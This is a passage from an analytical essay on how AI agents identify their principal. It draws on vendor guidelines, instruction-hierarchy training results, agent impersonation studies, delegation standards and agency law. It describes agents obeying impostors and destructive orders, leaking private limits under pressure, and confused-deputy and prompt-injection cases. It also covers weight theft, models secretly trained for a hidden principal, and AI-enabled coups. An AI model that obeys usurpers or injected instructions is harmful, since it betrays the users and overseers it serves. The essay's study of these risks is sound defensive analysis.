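The 2026 revision makes the reference to people more prominent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation of the framework, and that models must understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value. A message slot has no values, so the model must owe this duty to someone behind it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes these assumptions visible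 and lets the person correct them. If Mallory has taken over Alice's account, the model has Alice's priorities but receives Mallory's corrections. The chain of command favours Mallory's latest message, whereas faithfulness to Alice would require the model to consider why her priorities appear to have changed.

### Anthropic's three principals

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three kinds are Anthropic, operators (businesses or individuals who build on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though the ranking isn't strict. For instance, an operator may limit Claude to questions about cooking but may not turn it against the basic interests of the users it is talking to.

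Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of person or organization they are. An Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, is an operator. A hobbyist who builds an app and is its only user is both operator and user. Anthropic adopts this definition by channel more openly than OpenAI does. The reasons for trusting operators, however, concern the actual people or organizations in that role, who must accept Anthropic's usage policies and thereby take responsibility for how their products use Claude. Someone who breaks into an operator's account and rewrites its system prompt occupies the same role without having accepted those policies or that responsibility.

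Anthropic is a principal by identity. It doesn't normally take part in conversations, so Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic and be suspicious of unverified claims that it is. An Anthropic executive who types into an ordinary chat window therefore has a user's standing. If Claude's principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, which makes the principal an office in the sense discussed earlier, not the people who work there. Anthropic bases this on present laws and norms, which make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any special wisdom of its own.

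Sometimes text in the user's turn claims to come from the operator or from Anthropic. Unless the claim is verified or there is a clear sign that the user didn't write the text, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's trust. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. For example, if the operator allows swearing but a supposed message from the operator forbids it, Claude can simply comply, because it would stop swearing even if the user asked.

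As with the vandal in the off-switch game, an impostor who can only ask for caution does less harm, as long as the cautious option is safe. If Mallory poses as the operator and forbids all payments on the day Alice's rent is due, the order is restrictive but not safe for Alice.

### When someone has taken over the hierarchy

The constitution also covers cases where Claude gets strong evidence that its usual hierarchy of principals has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation. Claude should then withdraw its help and its ordinary obedience and become passive. It should do the same if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, copy itself to another computer, or resist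 retraining or shutdown.

A thief who has the weights controls every slot. He can write the system prompt, type the user's messages and forge the tool results. By channel, he would be Claude's operator and user at once. The clause denies him that standing, so at this point identity overrides channel. It would override credentials too, since a thief might well steal those along with the weights. The provision on misconduct goes beyond identity, because there the right body is still in charge and Claude should withdraw its help anyway. (Whether refusing a usurper belongs to alignment or is a separate safeguard is a question for later.)

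Claude may miss a theft of its weights, because everything it can learn about the theft reaches it through inputs the thief controls, and a careful thief would leave everything looking normal. The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is easier to cause. Mallory could tell Claude, in an ordinary app, that criminals have stolen its weights, and if Claude believed him, it would stop helping Alice. Requiring strong evidence makes false alarms less likely but also makes Claude slower to react to a real theft. Passivity limits the harm from both errors. If Claude wrongly suspects a theft, it stops helping but still lets Anthropic correct it. The drawback is that Claude also doesn't resist when the theft is real, so the thief may retrain it.

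OpenAI's 2026 revision has a new section on oversight. According to thezvi, GPT should actively support correction and shutdown, make its actions easy to understand, and flag any evidence that someone has compromised its oversight. A warning helps only if it reaches someone other than the person who compromised the oversight.

The table sorts the main rules. Neither company uses the terms identity, channel and credential, so the last column is an interpretation.

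| Rule | What decides | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: root rules | Being in the *Model Spec* | Identity, with OpenAI as the author |
| OpenAI: system-level instructions | OpenAI supplies them, and in a conversation a label marks them | Identity in the description, channel in practice |
| OpenAI: developer and user instructions | The label on the message | Channel |
| OpenAI: tool results and quotations | No authority unless someone with authority delegates it | Channel, which a principal can adjust |
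| Anthropic: operator or user | Role in the conversation | Channel |
| Anthropic: messages claiming to be from Anthropic | Whether there is verification | Identity, with a credential as possible evidence |
| Anthropic: compromised hierarchy | Whether the people in control have a right to it | Identity, overriding channel and credential |

### Training a model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to train language models to follow a ranking of instruction sources, since writing down a ranking doesn't make a model follow it. At the time, models often gave a sentence on a web page the same authority as a system prompt. Wallace and colleagues ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the output of models and tools, and generated examples to train models to follow this order.

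"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training a model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, a request such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish was split up so that the request for a poem, the language and the length appeared at different levels. The model was trained to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. Models need both kinds of example, because a model trained only on conflicts could do well by ignoring everything below the system message.

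The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model. The model's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63 per cent. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, improved by more than 30 per cent, although the training included no jailbreaks. It also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests.

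Such training data is built with correct labels, so a message in the user slot always comes from the user. The model learns how much weight to give each slot, but gets no practice in noticing when the wrong person is using one. If Alice's assistant learned these weights perfectly, it would never follow instructions in a web page, but it would still pay Mallory if he logged in as Alice.

OpenAI returned to the problem in 2026 with IH-Challenge, a dataset for reinforcement learning. This training is hard for three reasons. A model may fail because it can't carry out an instruction, which looks the same as failing to rank the instruction correctly. Real conflicts between instructions often require judgement, so they are hard to grade. And a model can score well by refusing too much. The dataset therefore uses simple tasks that a short program can check, and conflicts in which refusing everything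 doesn't earn a good score.

Training GPT-5 mini on this data, while another process kept generating new attacks, raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. The tests concentrate on difficult cases, and most conversations contain no conflict, so the remaining failure rate of about 6 per cent does not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. But an agent that reads thousands of web pages and emails for Alice will regularly encounter conflicts, even if they are rare.

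### Testing the ranking

Independent tests in 2025 found larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues built IHEval, a set of 3,538 examples across nine tasks in which instructions at different levels either agree or conflict. All the models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly. These models are well behind today's, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current models fail. But the same models could follow the same instructions when nothing contradicted them, so a model that can follow instructions can't necessarily rank them.

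OpenAI also measures how closely its models follow the *Model Spec* as a whole. For each test conversation, it samples the model's reply and gives it to an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, along with the *Model Spec* and a rubric that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. The grader scores the reply from 1 to 7 and explains the score. To check a rubric, people label some hypothetical replies as compliant or not, and OpenAI then reviews the cases where the rubric gives a different result.

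A test of this kind measures whether the model respects the labels, but not whether the labels are right, because the grader reads the same labelled conversation as the model. If Mallory's order is in Alice's user slot, a reply that serves him may deserve a score of 7.

### When other people can reach the agent

Failures to recognise the principal show up more clearly in agents that several people can contact. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues set up AI agents with lasting memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage and a command line. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some in good faith and some trying to cause trouble. Each agent had an owner, so the study shows what the agents did for people who were not their owners.

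Agents repeatedly complied with people who weren't their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information to them. In one of the eleven case studies, a researcher gave an account the same display name as an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already dealt with the owner, it noticed that the account's ID was different and refused. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the ID was still available, but the agent relied on the name and carried out destructive orders. This looks like the carelessness discussed earlier rather than an inability to tell people apart.

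The study was exploratory, and some participants were looking for weaknesses, so its eleven cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen in normal use. But they show that the failures are possible without any access to the model or its training. Chen and colleagues find similar patterns in the literature they review. Agents that work for someone over a long period can take on obligations to people who aren't their owners, accept superficial signs of identity as proof of authority, and let social pressure in one channel trigger actions in another.

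A voice assistant can make this mistake even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In studies covered by the review, assistants mistook nearby people, or people with similar voices, for the primary user. A remark from the next table could then change Alice's order, or someone else could get information meant for her. Researchers have trained models to distinguish a third party's speech from the user's, and have tested speaker verification in related settings. The review found no test of whether this would stop a person with a similar voice from passing as the owner of private information.

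An agent in an organisation may identify everyone correctly and still misjudge their authority. Some assistants followed a junior person's instruction over a senior one's, and others resolved the same kind of conflict inconsistently. Messages from colleagues, customers or a trusted company channel could lead an agent to use its tools for something other than what its user wanted. In one system of linked agents, an invalid approval resulted in a booking. Because the task appeared to have succeeded, the person whose approval was missing would have had trouble noticing the error.

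Some researchers have tried to fix this by replacing the single "user" label with a permission record for each person, which states who they are, what they may order and which resources they may use. Their systems also log whose authority each action was taken under. This design relies less on the channel an instruction arrives through and more on who sent it, though it still needs some proof that the person typing is the one in the record. Such fixes are in the minority. Of the 118 cases of risk that Chen and colleagues identified, 32 came with a response that someone had built or tested, 70 with only a proposal, and 16 with neither. The cases cover privacy and conversation as well as authority, and just over half of the studies were preprints, so the numbers are a better guide to the state of the research than to the danger to users.

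### Loyalty under pressure

An agent may also know who its principal is and still stop acting in that person's interest. Suppose Alice has an agent sell her car and tells it privately that she would accept 4,000 pounds. A buyer who keeps pressing may get the agent to reveal this figure or make concessions she never approved. Chen and colleagues report that agents negotiating for one person have done both.

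One study in the review tested a remedy called a "principal-loyalty scaffold", which is built around the model rather than trained into it. The scaffold instructs the agent to put the principal's briefing, private limits and stated positions first when the other side applies pressure. It also includes cues about who is reading each message, so the agent can treat its principal differently from third parties. Alice's agent needs both parts, because it should hide her 4,000-pound limit from the buyer but tell Alice what it is if she asks.

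The remedy still involves a trade-off, because agents that protected their principal's information and positions also risked refusing too many legitimate requests. A buyer is entitled to know the car's mileage, and an agent that treats this question as an attack will lose Alice the sale, so loyalty to her can't simply mean giving other people as little as possible. The remedy also depends on accurate cues. If the application takes the reader's identity from the account, and Mallory has logged in as Alice, the scaffold will identify him as the principal and the agent will give him her lowest price.

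## Can credentials settle who the principal is?

The obvious remedy against impostors is better proof of identity, which security engineers have worked on for decades. They distinguish authentication, which is checking who someone is, from authorisation, which is settling what that person may do. A bank can be certain that it is dealing with Alice and still refuse to let her empty her employer's account. A shop can let whoever holds a gift card spend the balance without knowing who they are.

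A credential can help to establish who is asking and what they may order, but it wasn't designed to show what anyone wants. Alice may be entitled to send 5,000 pounds to her brother without wanting to.

### "Speaks for"

The classical theory comes from *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992) by Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi and colleagues. They use "principal" in a wider sense, for anything that can make a statement to a computer or hold rights on it, including a person, a machine, a key or a wire. This is still the usual sense in computer security. For example, *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI assistant as a principal alongside the user who approves its requests. Here, "party" means a principal in this wider sense.

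A person can't address a computer directly. Alice's order reaches her bank through keystrokes, a phone and a network, so all the bank ever receives is a message on some channel. Lampson and colleagues connect the channel to the person with a relation called "speaks for", written ⇒. Its main rule is

if A ⇒ B and A says *s*, then B says *s*.

"Says" is a technical term here and applies to keys and wires as well as people. A party can also authorize another to speak for it, because if B says that A speaks for B, then A does.

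Suppose the bank receives an order to pay 80 pounds, signed with a key stored in Alice's phone. The bank can then reason as follows:

1. The signature is valid, so the key says "Pay 80 pounds."
2. Alice registered the key at her branch, so the key speaks for Alice.
3. Therefore Alice says "Pay 80 pounds."
4. The bank's list of permissions allows Alice to pay from this account, so the bank pays.

The first three steps are authentication and the last is authorisation. If Mallory steals the phone, unlocks it and orders a payment of 5,000 pounds, all four steps still go through, and the bank concludes that Alice says "Pay 5,000 pounds", although she is asleep. Step 2 is now false if it was a claim about where messages signed with this key come from, but it still holds if it was a decision by the bank to treat them as Alice's statements. The logic works on either reading, so it doesn't answer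 the earlier question of whether a credential is only evidence of who the principal is.

The theory also has a compound party, "A for B", meaning A acting on B's behalf with B's consent. If an assistant logs in with Alice's own password, the bank can't tell it apart from Alice. If it has its own key and acts as "the assistant for Alice", the bank can give this combination fewer rights than Alice has, such as letting it pay bills but not close the account.

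### The confused deputy

Knowing who everybody is doesn't prevent every mistake about authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. It had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the customers' billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

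The compiler had authority from both its installers and its user, and it could not indicate which it was relying on when it opened a file, so the problem arose without anyone impersonating anyone else. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user without that right would have no such token to pass.

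AI agents can make the same mistake with each other, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Suppose Alice has a diary agent that may not spend money and a payments agent that may. After receiving a stranger's invitation, the diary agent requests a deposit of 60 pounds from the payments agent. The payments agent correctly identifies the diary agent but wrongly assumes that Alice approved the request. Reid and colleagues think agents built on language models are especially prone to this mistake because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They recommend narrowing an agent's authority at each handover and checking it again at every privileged action, so that a request from another agent never counts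 as proof that anyone authorised it.

Limits on an agent also work only if they cover every way it could produce the result they are meant to prevent. *AuthorityLens* compares the permission settings of several coding agents with what the agents can do, and finds that the two often differ. In one product, a planning mode restricts ordinary file editing but leaves the agent a command line, which it can use to make the same changes.

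### One payment, step by step

Suppose Alice wants her assistant to pay an electricity bill of 80 pounds from her bank account. If the bank supports it, the payment could go like this:

1. Alice signs in on the bank's own page with her password and her phone. The assistant never receives the password.
2. The bank shows her what the assistant has asked for. She agrees, and the bank issues a token that allows payments of up to 100 pounds each to her existing payees until midnight.
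3. The assistant sends the token to the bank's payment service, with an order to pay the electricity company 80 pounds.
4. The service checks that the bank issued the token, that it hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it, and that its scope, meaning the set of actions it permits, covers the order.
5. The service makes the payment and records the time, the payee, the token, the assistant and Alice.

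The first four steps can use standards that websites already rely on. OpenID Connect covers signing in, and OAuth 2.0 covers the limited token. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, finds that OAuth handles delegation from one party to another well. It also rates SPIFFE, a standard for proving which running program is at the other end of a connection, as ready for production use.

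The record in the last step is less reliable. A token can have a separate field for the party acting on Alice's behalf, but this is useful only if the agent has its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as independent identities. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and the rest let them use human credentials. At a company that uses shared keys or human credentials, the record may show only that some person or program used the account.

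In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues propose filling this gap by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. One token would identify the user, another would describe the agent, and a third would record that this user has authorised this agent within stated limits. South and colleagues also propose translating permissions from ordinary language into rules that a service can check. "Don't spend much on travel" would have to become a spending limit, a period and a list of sellers, and Alice should check the translation before she agrees to it.

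Permission is harder to verify when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose Alice allows her assistant to spend 600 pounds on a trip. The assistant allots 400 pounds for the flight to a travel agent's program, which passes the job to an airline's program. The airline's program should be unable to spend more than 400 pounds or book a hotel, and whoever takes the money should be able to trace the permission back to Alice. Each handover must narrow the permission. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain, and they consider this the central gap in accountability.

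Even a single handover can go wrong if authority changes or runs out between the grant and the payment. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system by their company, ChainIT, that checks authority immediately before each payment. Suppose, for example, that a token allows 100 pounds in total, and two orders for 80 pounds each arrive at the same moment. If the service checks both orders before it subtracts either, it will approve both, and 160 pounds will leave the account. ChainIT's system would reserve 80 pounds for one order before checking the other, leaving only 20 pounds available.

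The system would then issue a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. The credential is bound to a digest, a code computed from the payee, the amount and other details. If anyone changes the payee after Alice approves the payment, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails. This is a vendor's account of its own design, so it is better evidence of what engineers think is missing than of how well the design works.

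| Part of the process | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signing in and giving one program a limited token | Deployed standards |
| Proving which running program is connecting | Deployed standard |
| A separate identity for the agent, tied to the user | Partly possible with existing standards; the three-token scheme is a proposal |
| Checking a chain of several agents back to the user | No deployed standard |
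| A single-use credential, checked against a current record of authority | ChainIT's own design |

### What a valid credential proves

When the service accepts the token in step 4, it has good evidence that the sender has the token and that the bank granted the scope. With some tokens, the sender must also prove possession of a key, so a copied token is useless without it. All this assumes that the bank kept its keys safe and checked Alice's identity properly when she signed in.

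Like the password in the cases of the thief and the robber, the token doesn't prove that Alice is behind the order, or that she acted freely. It also doesn't prove that she wants this particular payment. If she has ten payees, the token allows the assistant to pay each of them 100 pounds before midnight, even if she wants only one payment of 80 pounds.

Alice could ask for a token that covers only 80 pounds to the electricity company, but if she did this for every bill, she would be doing much of the assistant's work. Delegation saves her effort because one permission covers many payments, which may include some she doesn't want. Even when she approves an exact payment, she may not want it, for example if she doesn't know that the bill is for a flat she has already left.

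A valid signature can also outlast the authority behind it. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a finance director whose key still works after the company has changed her powers. In another example, a company approves an invoice, the supplier's account number then changes, and the payment goes to the new account. They therefore keep authority in a separate, versioned record and treat the credential only as a reason to consult that record.

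Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Anyone with a model's weights can also run many copies at once, and telling the copies apart for certain requires tying each one to particular hardware.

### When the record leads to nobody

If a payment is wrong, someone has to find out which agent made it and on whose authority. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate problems, because an organisation may identify the agent at fault and still be unable to trace it to an accountable person. They describe three ways this happens.

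The agent may have used shared credentials. If six people and two programs all use an account called "finance", an action can be traced to the account but not to whoever used it. An agent may also work for several people while the organisation keeps no record of who requested each task. The agent then has its own identity, but nobody can tell whether Alice or Bob ordered the chairs. Finally, the organisation's identity system may not link the agent to an accountable owner, perhaps because nobody filled in that field.

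These are failures of record-keeping. The agent may have served the right person in all three cases, and a perfect record would not have made it more loyal. As a remedy, Reid and colleagues propose linking each agent to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour. But this accountable owner may not be the person the agent served. In a large company, the owner might be an IT manager who knows nothing about Alice's chairs. A separate record for each task would still be needed to show that the order came from Alice.

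Reid and colleagues say that mature standards can already close these gaps, whereas Otsuka and colleagues conclude that more engineering alone won't close the gaps they found. The two claims are compatible because the Australian framework covers a single organisation that governs all its agents and can stop issuing shared accounts. The survey mostly covers agents that cross from one organisation to another, where nobody can impose a common system.

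In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a severe case of the second situation. In 2030, a user lets an AI improve a slow internet connection, and it enlists many copies of itself and agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the route.

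Their solution is a new kind of company, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. Each company would have a digital certificate, and an action that didn't carry it would not legally count as the company's. This definition relies purely on a credential, but it determines whose act something is, not whose wishes an AI should serve. It seems better suited to contracts than to break-ins. A seller can refuse to deal with an AI that presents no certificate, but an AI that breaks into a network has no reason to present one.

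### When appearances bind the principal

Agency law has long dealt with people who seem to have authority but may not. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an agent's actual authority comes from what the principal has indicated to the agent, and includes implied authority, which is what the agent reasonably understands the principal to have permitted. In their example, someone tells an assistant that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over others that charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to do so, given the urgency and the lack of further instructions.

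A token with a $100 limit would have blocked the courier. Kolt describes authority in agency law as a continuing process of interpretation, in which the agent must reasonably infer what the principal desires and must sometimes ask. An agent's legal authority therefore depends partly on what the principal wants, whereas a token's permissions do not. This makes the token easier to check, but a poor guide when Alice's instructions leave something open.

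Apparent authority depends instead on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a company tells its suppliers that Bob is its buyer, then withdraws his authority without telling them. If Bob orders 50 chairs the next day, the company has to pay, because its own statement led the supplier to reasonably believe that he could buy on its behalf. If Mallory prints business cards with the company's name and orders the same chairs, the supplier may be just as convinced, but apparent authority doesn't bind the company because it did nothing to create that belief.

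A thief who uses Alice's password doesn't usually have apparent authority to act for her, though a statute or her contract with the bank may still make her bear the loss. The case is harder to decide if she lent someone the password to check her balance and he used it to pay himself, because she helped create the appearance that he had authority.

Even when Bob's order binds the company, the company remains the principal. The law only makes the company, rather than the supplier, bear the cost of the misunderstanding. A bank can use credentials in the same way, holding Alice responsible for payments made with her token without claiming that she made or wanted them.

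Both articles warn against simply transferring these rules to AI. Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems but doubts its remedies will work. Profit shares and penalties influence people because people care about money, and an AI agent may not. Its failures may also come from incompetence more often than from disloyalty. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Kolt also asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the AI that created it or to the human as well, and what it should do if their interests conflict.

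Desai and Riedl object that agency requires the consent of both parties, which software can't give, and that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter software. They suggest using agency law to specify goals to meet and harms to avoid, then looking for ways to engineer systems that do so. For example, a seller needs to know whether a buyer is acting for someone else and, if so, whom. If a human agent conceals the principal's identity, the law makes the agent a party to the contract, which gives the agent a reason to disclose it. A seller's computer system can instead reject any order that arrives without the principal's identity and the limits of the agent's authority. Desai and Riedl think this could be more dependable than the law's reliance on good behaviour and fear of liability.

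They are also more confident than Kolt in the existing infrastructure of online commerce. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, while they point out that an AI agent can't buy anything without the seller's cooperation. Their argument is strongest for sellers, who can demand a credential before dealing with an agent. It helps an assistant less when it receives a message in Alice's name. Actual authority has to come from the principal, so a forged order gives the assistant none, but the assistant still has to recognise the forgery.

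### Credentials as a working definition

An engineer could accept all these limits and still define the principal, for everyday purposes, as whoever presents a valid credential. An assistant that serves Alice "by identity" has to recognise her by some sign, and most signs are worse than a credential. Her writing style, for example, is easy to imitate, and two programs may disagree about whether a message sounds like her. Programs can check a signature thousands of times a day without disturbing her, and they will agree on whether it is valid.

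A limited credential also limits the loss when the assistant serves the wrong person, even if the assistant's judgement doesn't improve. If Mallory steals Alice's password, he can take the 5,000 pounds in her account. If he steals a token that allows 100 pounds in total and expires at midnight, he can take at most 100 pounds, and only until then.

If the token identifies both the assistant and Alice, an auditor can later list every order that relied on it, and Alice can pick out the ones she didn't give. With a shared account, she would first have to work out which orders were placed in her name.

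Finally, Alice can have a credential revoked, but this protects her only if the cancellation reaches agents that are already working. Reid and colleagues warn that checking permissions once, at the start of a long task, is not enough. They also describe subagents that keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped, and recommend passing the shutdown down the chain of subagents and giving every agent a time limit.

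Revoking a credential depends on somebody whose authority doesn't come from that credential. When Alice reports the theft, Mallory may be the only person with a working token. The bank still cancels it at Alice's request because it can identify her in some other way, perhaps by her passport.

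## Is an agent that obeys whoever controls its inputs aligned?

A bank can cancel a stolen token because its record of Alice doesn't depend on the token. Some agents have no such record. Suppose an assistant competently does whatever the person at its controls wants. On Monday Alice controls it, and it pays her bills and finds her cheaper insurance. On Tuesday Mallory takes control and has it empty Alice's account, which it does just as readily. The assistant that aimed to serve Alice and mistook Mallory's message for hers was deceived, but this one wasn't, because it has no aim concerning Alice in particular.

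There are at least four answers to whether this assistant is aligned, and three cases help to test them. In the first, Mallory has stolen Alice's account and the assistant doesn't know. In the second, Alice has lawfully sold her business, including the assistant, to Bob. In the third, Mallory has told the assistant that he stole the account, and it keeps working for him.

| Answer | Stolen account | Sale to Bob | Known usurper |
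|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with its controller | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| No, it is only obedient | Not aligned | Not aligned, though Bob gets what he wants | Not aligned |
| Aligned with whom? | With Mallory, not with Alice | With Bob, no longer with Alice | With Mallory, not with Alice |
| It depends on the controller's right | Not aligned with a rightful principal | Aligned | Not aligned, and it knows why |

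### Yes, and the harm is misuse

The case for "yes" is that the assistant has the same motive and skill on both days, so if it was aligned on Monday, it should still be aligned on Tuesday. A car doesn't become defective when someone steals it. Christiano's definition seems to support this, since it concerns only the assistant's motive and allows H to want bad things. On this view, the problem on Tuesday was the theft, and the remedy is better security.

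People who work on security often make a similar distinction. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) distinguishes AI systems that misbehave without any attacker, systems that attackers steer with specially constructed input, and systems that attackers simply use. Mallory's theft fits the last category best, because he needs no specially constructed input once he has the account.

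The same thought appears in a discussion of coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. One commenter imagined learning that someone had told AIs to take over a country and that the AIs had handed power directly to that person. The commenter concluded that "alignment is working". That conclusion makes sense if the main fear is an AI that seizes power and keeps it.

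But the argument from Monday to Tuesday also works in reverse. If an assistant that robs Alice on Tuesday isn't aligned, and nothing in it has changed, then it wasn't aligned on Monday either, and Alice was lucky that nobody else was typing. The fact that the assistant didn't change shows only that it was aligned on both days or on neither.

Calling the theft misuse doesn't show that the assistant is aligned either. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes the usual categories: in misuse the people involved wanted the bad outcome, in misalignment the AI wanted it, and in an accident those in power didn't want it but it happened through error. Her example is a businessman who buys a strategy AI that will save his firm, although he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping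 21st-century businesses thriving. Grace argues that this outcome required both a misuser and a misaligned AI.

Mallory's theft also had more than one cause. It needed a thief and an assistant that would rob Alice for anyone who asked. If the manufacturer left out identity checks because customers found them annoying, that contributed too. Grace's category of accident is hard to apply here, because the person in power over the assistant on Tuesday was Mallory, and he got what he wanted.

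Ben Pace (2019), in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, asks whether a system is useful and whether it is secure, and avoids the word "alignment". He argues that if a useful system faces much more powerful optimisers (agents or processes that search effectively for ways to achieve a goal), and nobody has secured it against them, they will take it over and it will stop being useful. His terms leave little to dispute about Alice's assistant, which is useful to whoever controls it but not secure for her.

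Pace is mainly worried about optimisers that arise inside the AI. Rohin Shah replies that he would rather build systems that try to do what we want, so that they never become adversaries, than try to secure hostile ones. That is sensible advice about a hostile AI, but it doesn't protect Alice from Mallory, who is already an adversary. Another comment in the thread quotes the "Omni Test" of whether an AI would hurt us if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. Whether the obedient assistant would hurt us depends entirely on who is typing.

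### The charge of triviality

If the controller is always the principal, an obedient agent can never be misaligned. The "yes" answer amounts to this definition:

A is aligned at time *t* if A is trying to do what the person who controls A at *t* wants.

An agent that always tries to do what its controller wants meets this condition at every *t*, whoever the controller is and whatever they order. Calling the agent "aligned" then adds nothing to calling it "obedient". If a shop sold Alice an assistant certified as aligned in this sense, she would know that it will try to do what she wants while she controls it, but not whether it will protect her interests when she doesn't.

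A defender can reply that the definition still excludes an AI that pretends to follow orders while pursuing its own goal, and many researchers worry about that kind of AI more than about thieves. The defender can add that a definition of alignment isn't flawed just because an agent that meets it can never be misaligned, just as a definition of "waterproof" isn't flawed because a waterproof coat can never leak.

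This reply works only if we can identify who controls the agent without looking at whom it obeys. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model to serve a hidden principal. If the controller is whoever can enter the model's prompts, the model is misaligned, because it isn't trying to do what that person wants. But if the controller is whoever the model serves, the model is aligned with the hidden principal, and the definition is circular. The robbery discussed earlier raises the same difficulty, since Alice typed the order but the robber chose it.

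So the charge is only partly right. A careful version of the "yes" answer does distinguish an obedient AI from a scheming one, but it counts an assistant's refusal to obey Mallory as a failure of alignment. This is odd when Mallory confesses to being a usurper, because an assistant that stopped work at that point would become less aligned by doing so.

### No, because obedience is not loyalty

Alice might say that the assistant was never hers. If Mallory had been at the keyboard on Monday, it would have served him, so it did good work for her that day only because she had the keyboard. An agent that responds only to an input channel has no principal in the ordinary sense, because a channel has no wishes. Harms refuses to treat a developer console as a principal, which is close to this view.

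Under the law of agency, too, the relationship is between particular parties, who must both consent to it. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), stress that the agent must act only for the principal's benefit, and that loyalty "is not synonymous with alignment". In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it from a seller charging $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the better offer. The agent followed the instruction but was disloyal, and a human agent who did the same would have broken the law.

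However, agents often work for people they have never met. A taxi driver starts the day with no particular passenger in mind, yet he works for each person who gets in. So the lack of a particular person in mind doesn't by itself show that an agent has no principal. But once Alice is in the taxi, the driver won't change course because a stranger shouts through the window, whereas Alice's assistant would obey a stranger who took control of its inputs.

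The sale to Bob is awkward for the "no" answer, which implies that the assistant isn't aligned with Bob even though it starts serving him the moment he takes over, as everybody wants. A defender of that answer can say that the assistant gets this right by luck, since it would have switched to a burglar just as readily. But an assistant loyal to Alice herself might refuse to switch at all. To serve Bob for the right reason, an assistant has to be able to tell a sale from a burglary.

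The question hardly matters for some machines, such as a public library's catalogue terminal, which should answer whoever uses it. Obeying whoever controls the inputs becomes a problem when the machine can spend someone's money or reveal their secrets, because its actions then affect a person who may not be the one giving the instructions.

### Aligned with whom?

LaCroix would call the question incomplete, because he holds that misalignment is always relative to a particular principal or set of principals. A model can, on his account, be well aligned relative to one and misaligned relative to another. He considers alignment with all relevant principals, along all three of his dimensions, an incoherent idea for sufficiently complex systems. Alignment is easier for a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because its goal is easy to state and few people have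 a direct stake in it.

This removes the apparent contradiction between the first two answers. On Tuesday the assistant is aligned with Mallory and misaligned with Alice, just as a house can be north of one town and south of another. It also explains why the coup commenter's remark sounds wrong to many people. The AIs were aligned with the person who gave the order and, presumably, badly misaligned with everyone else in the country.

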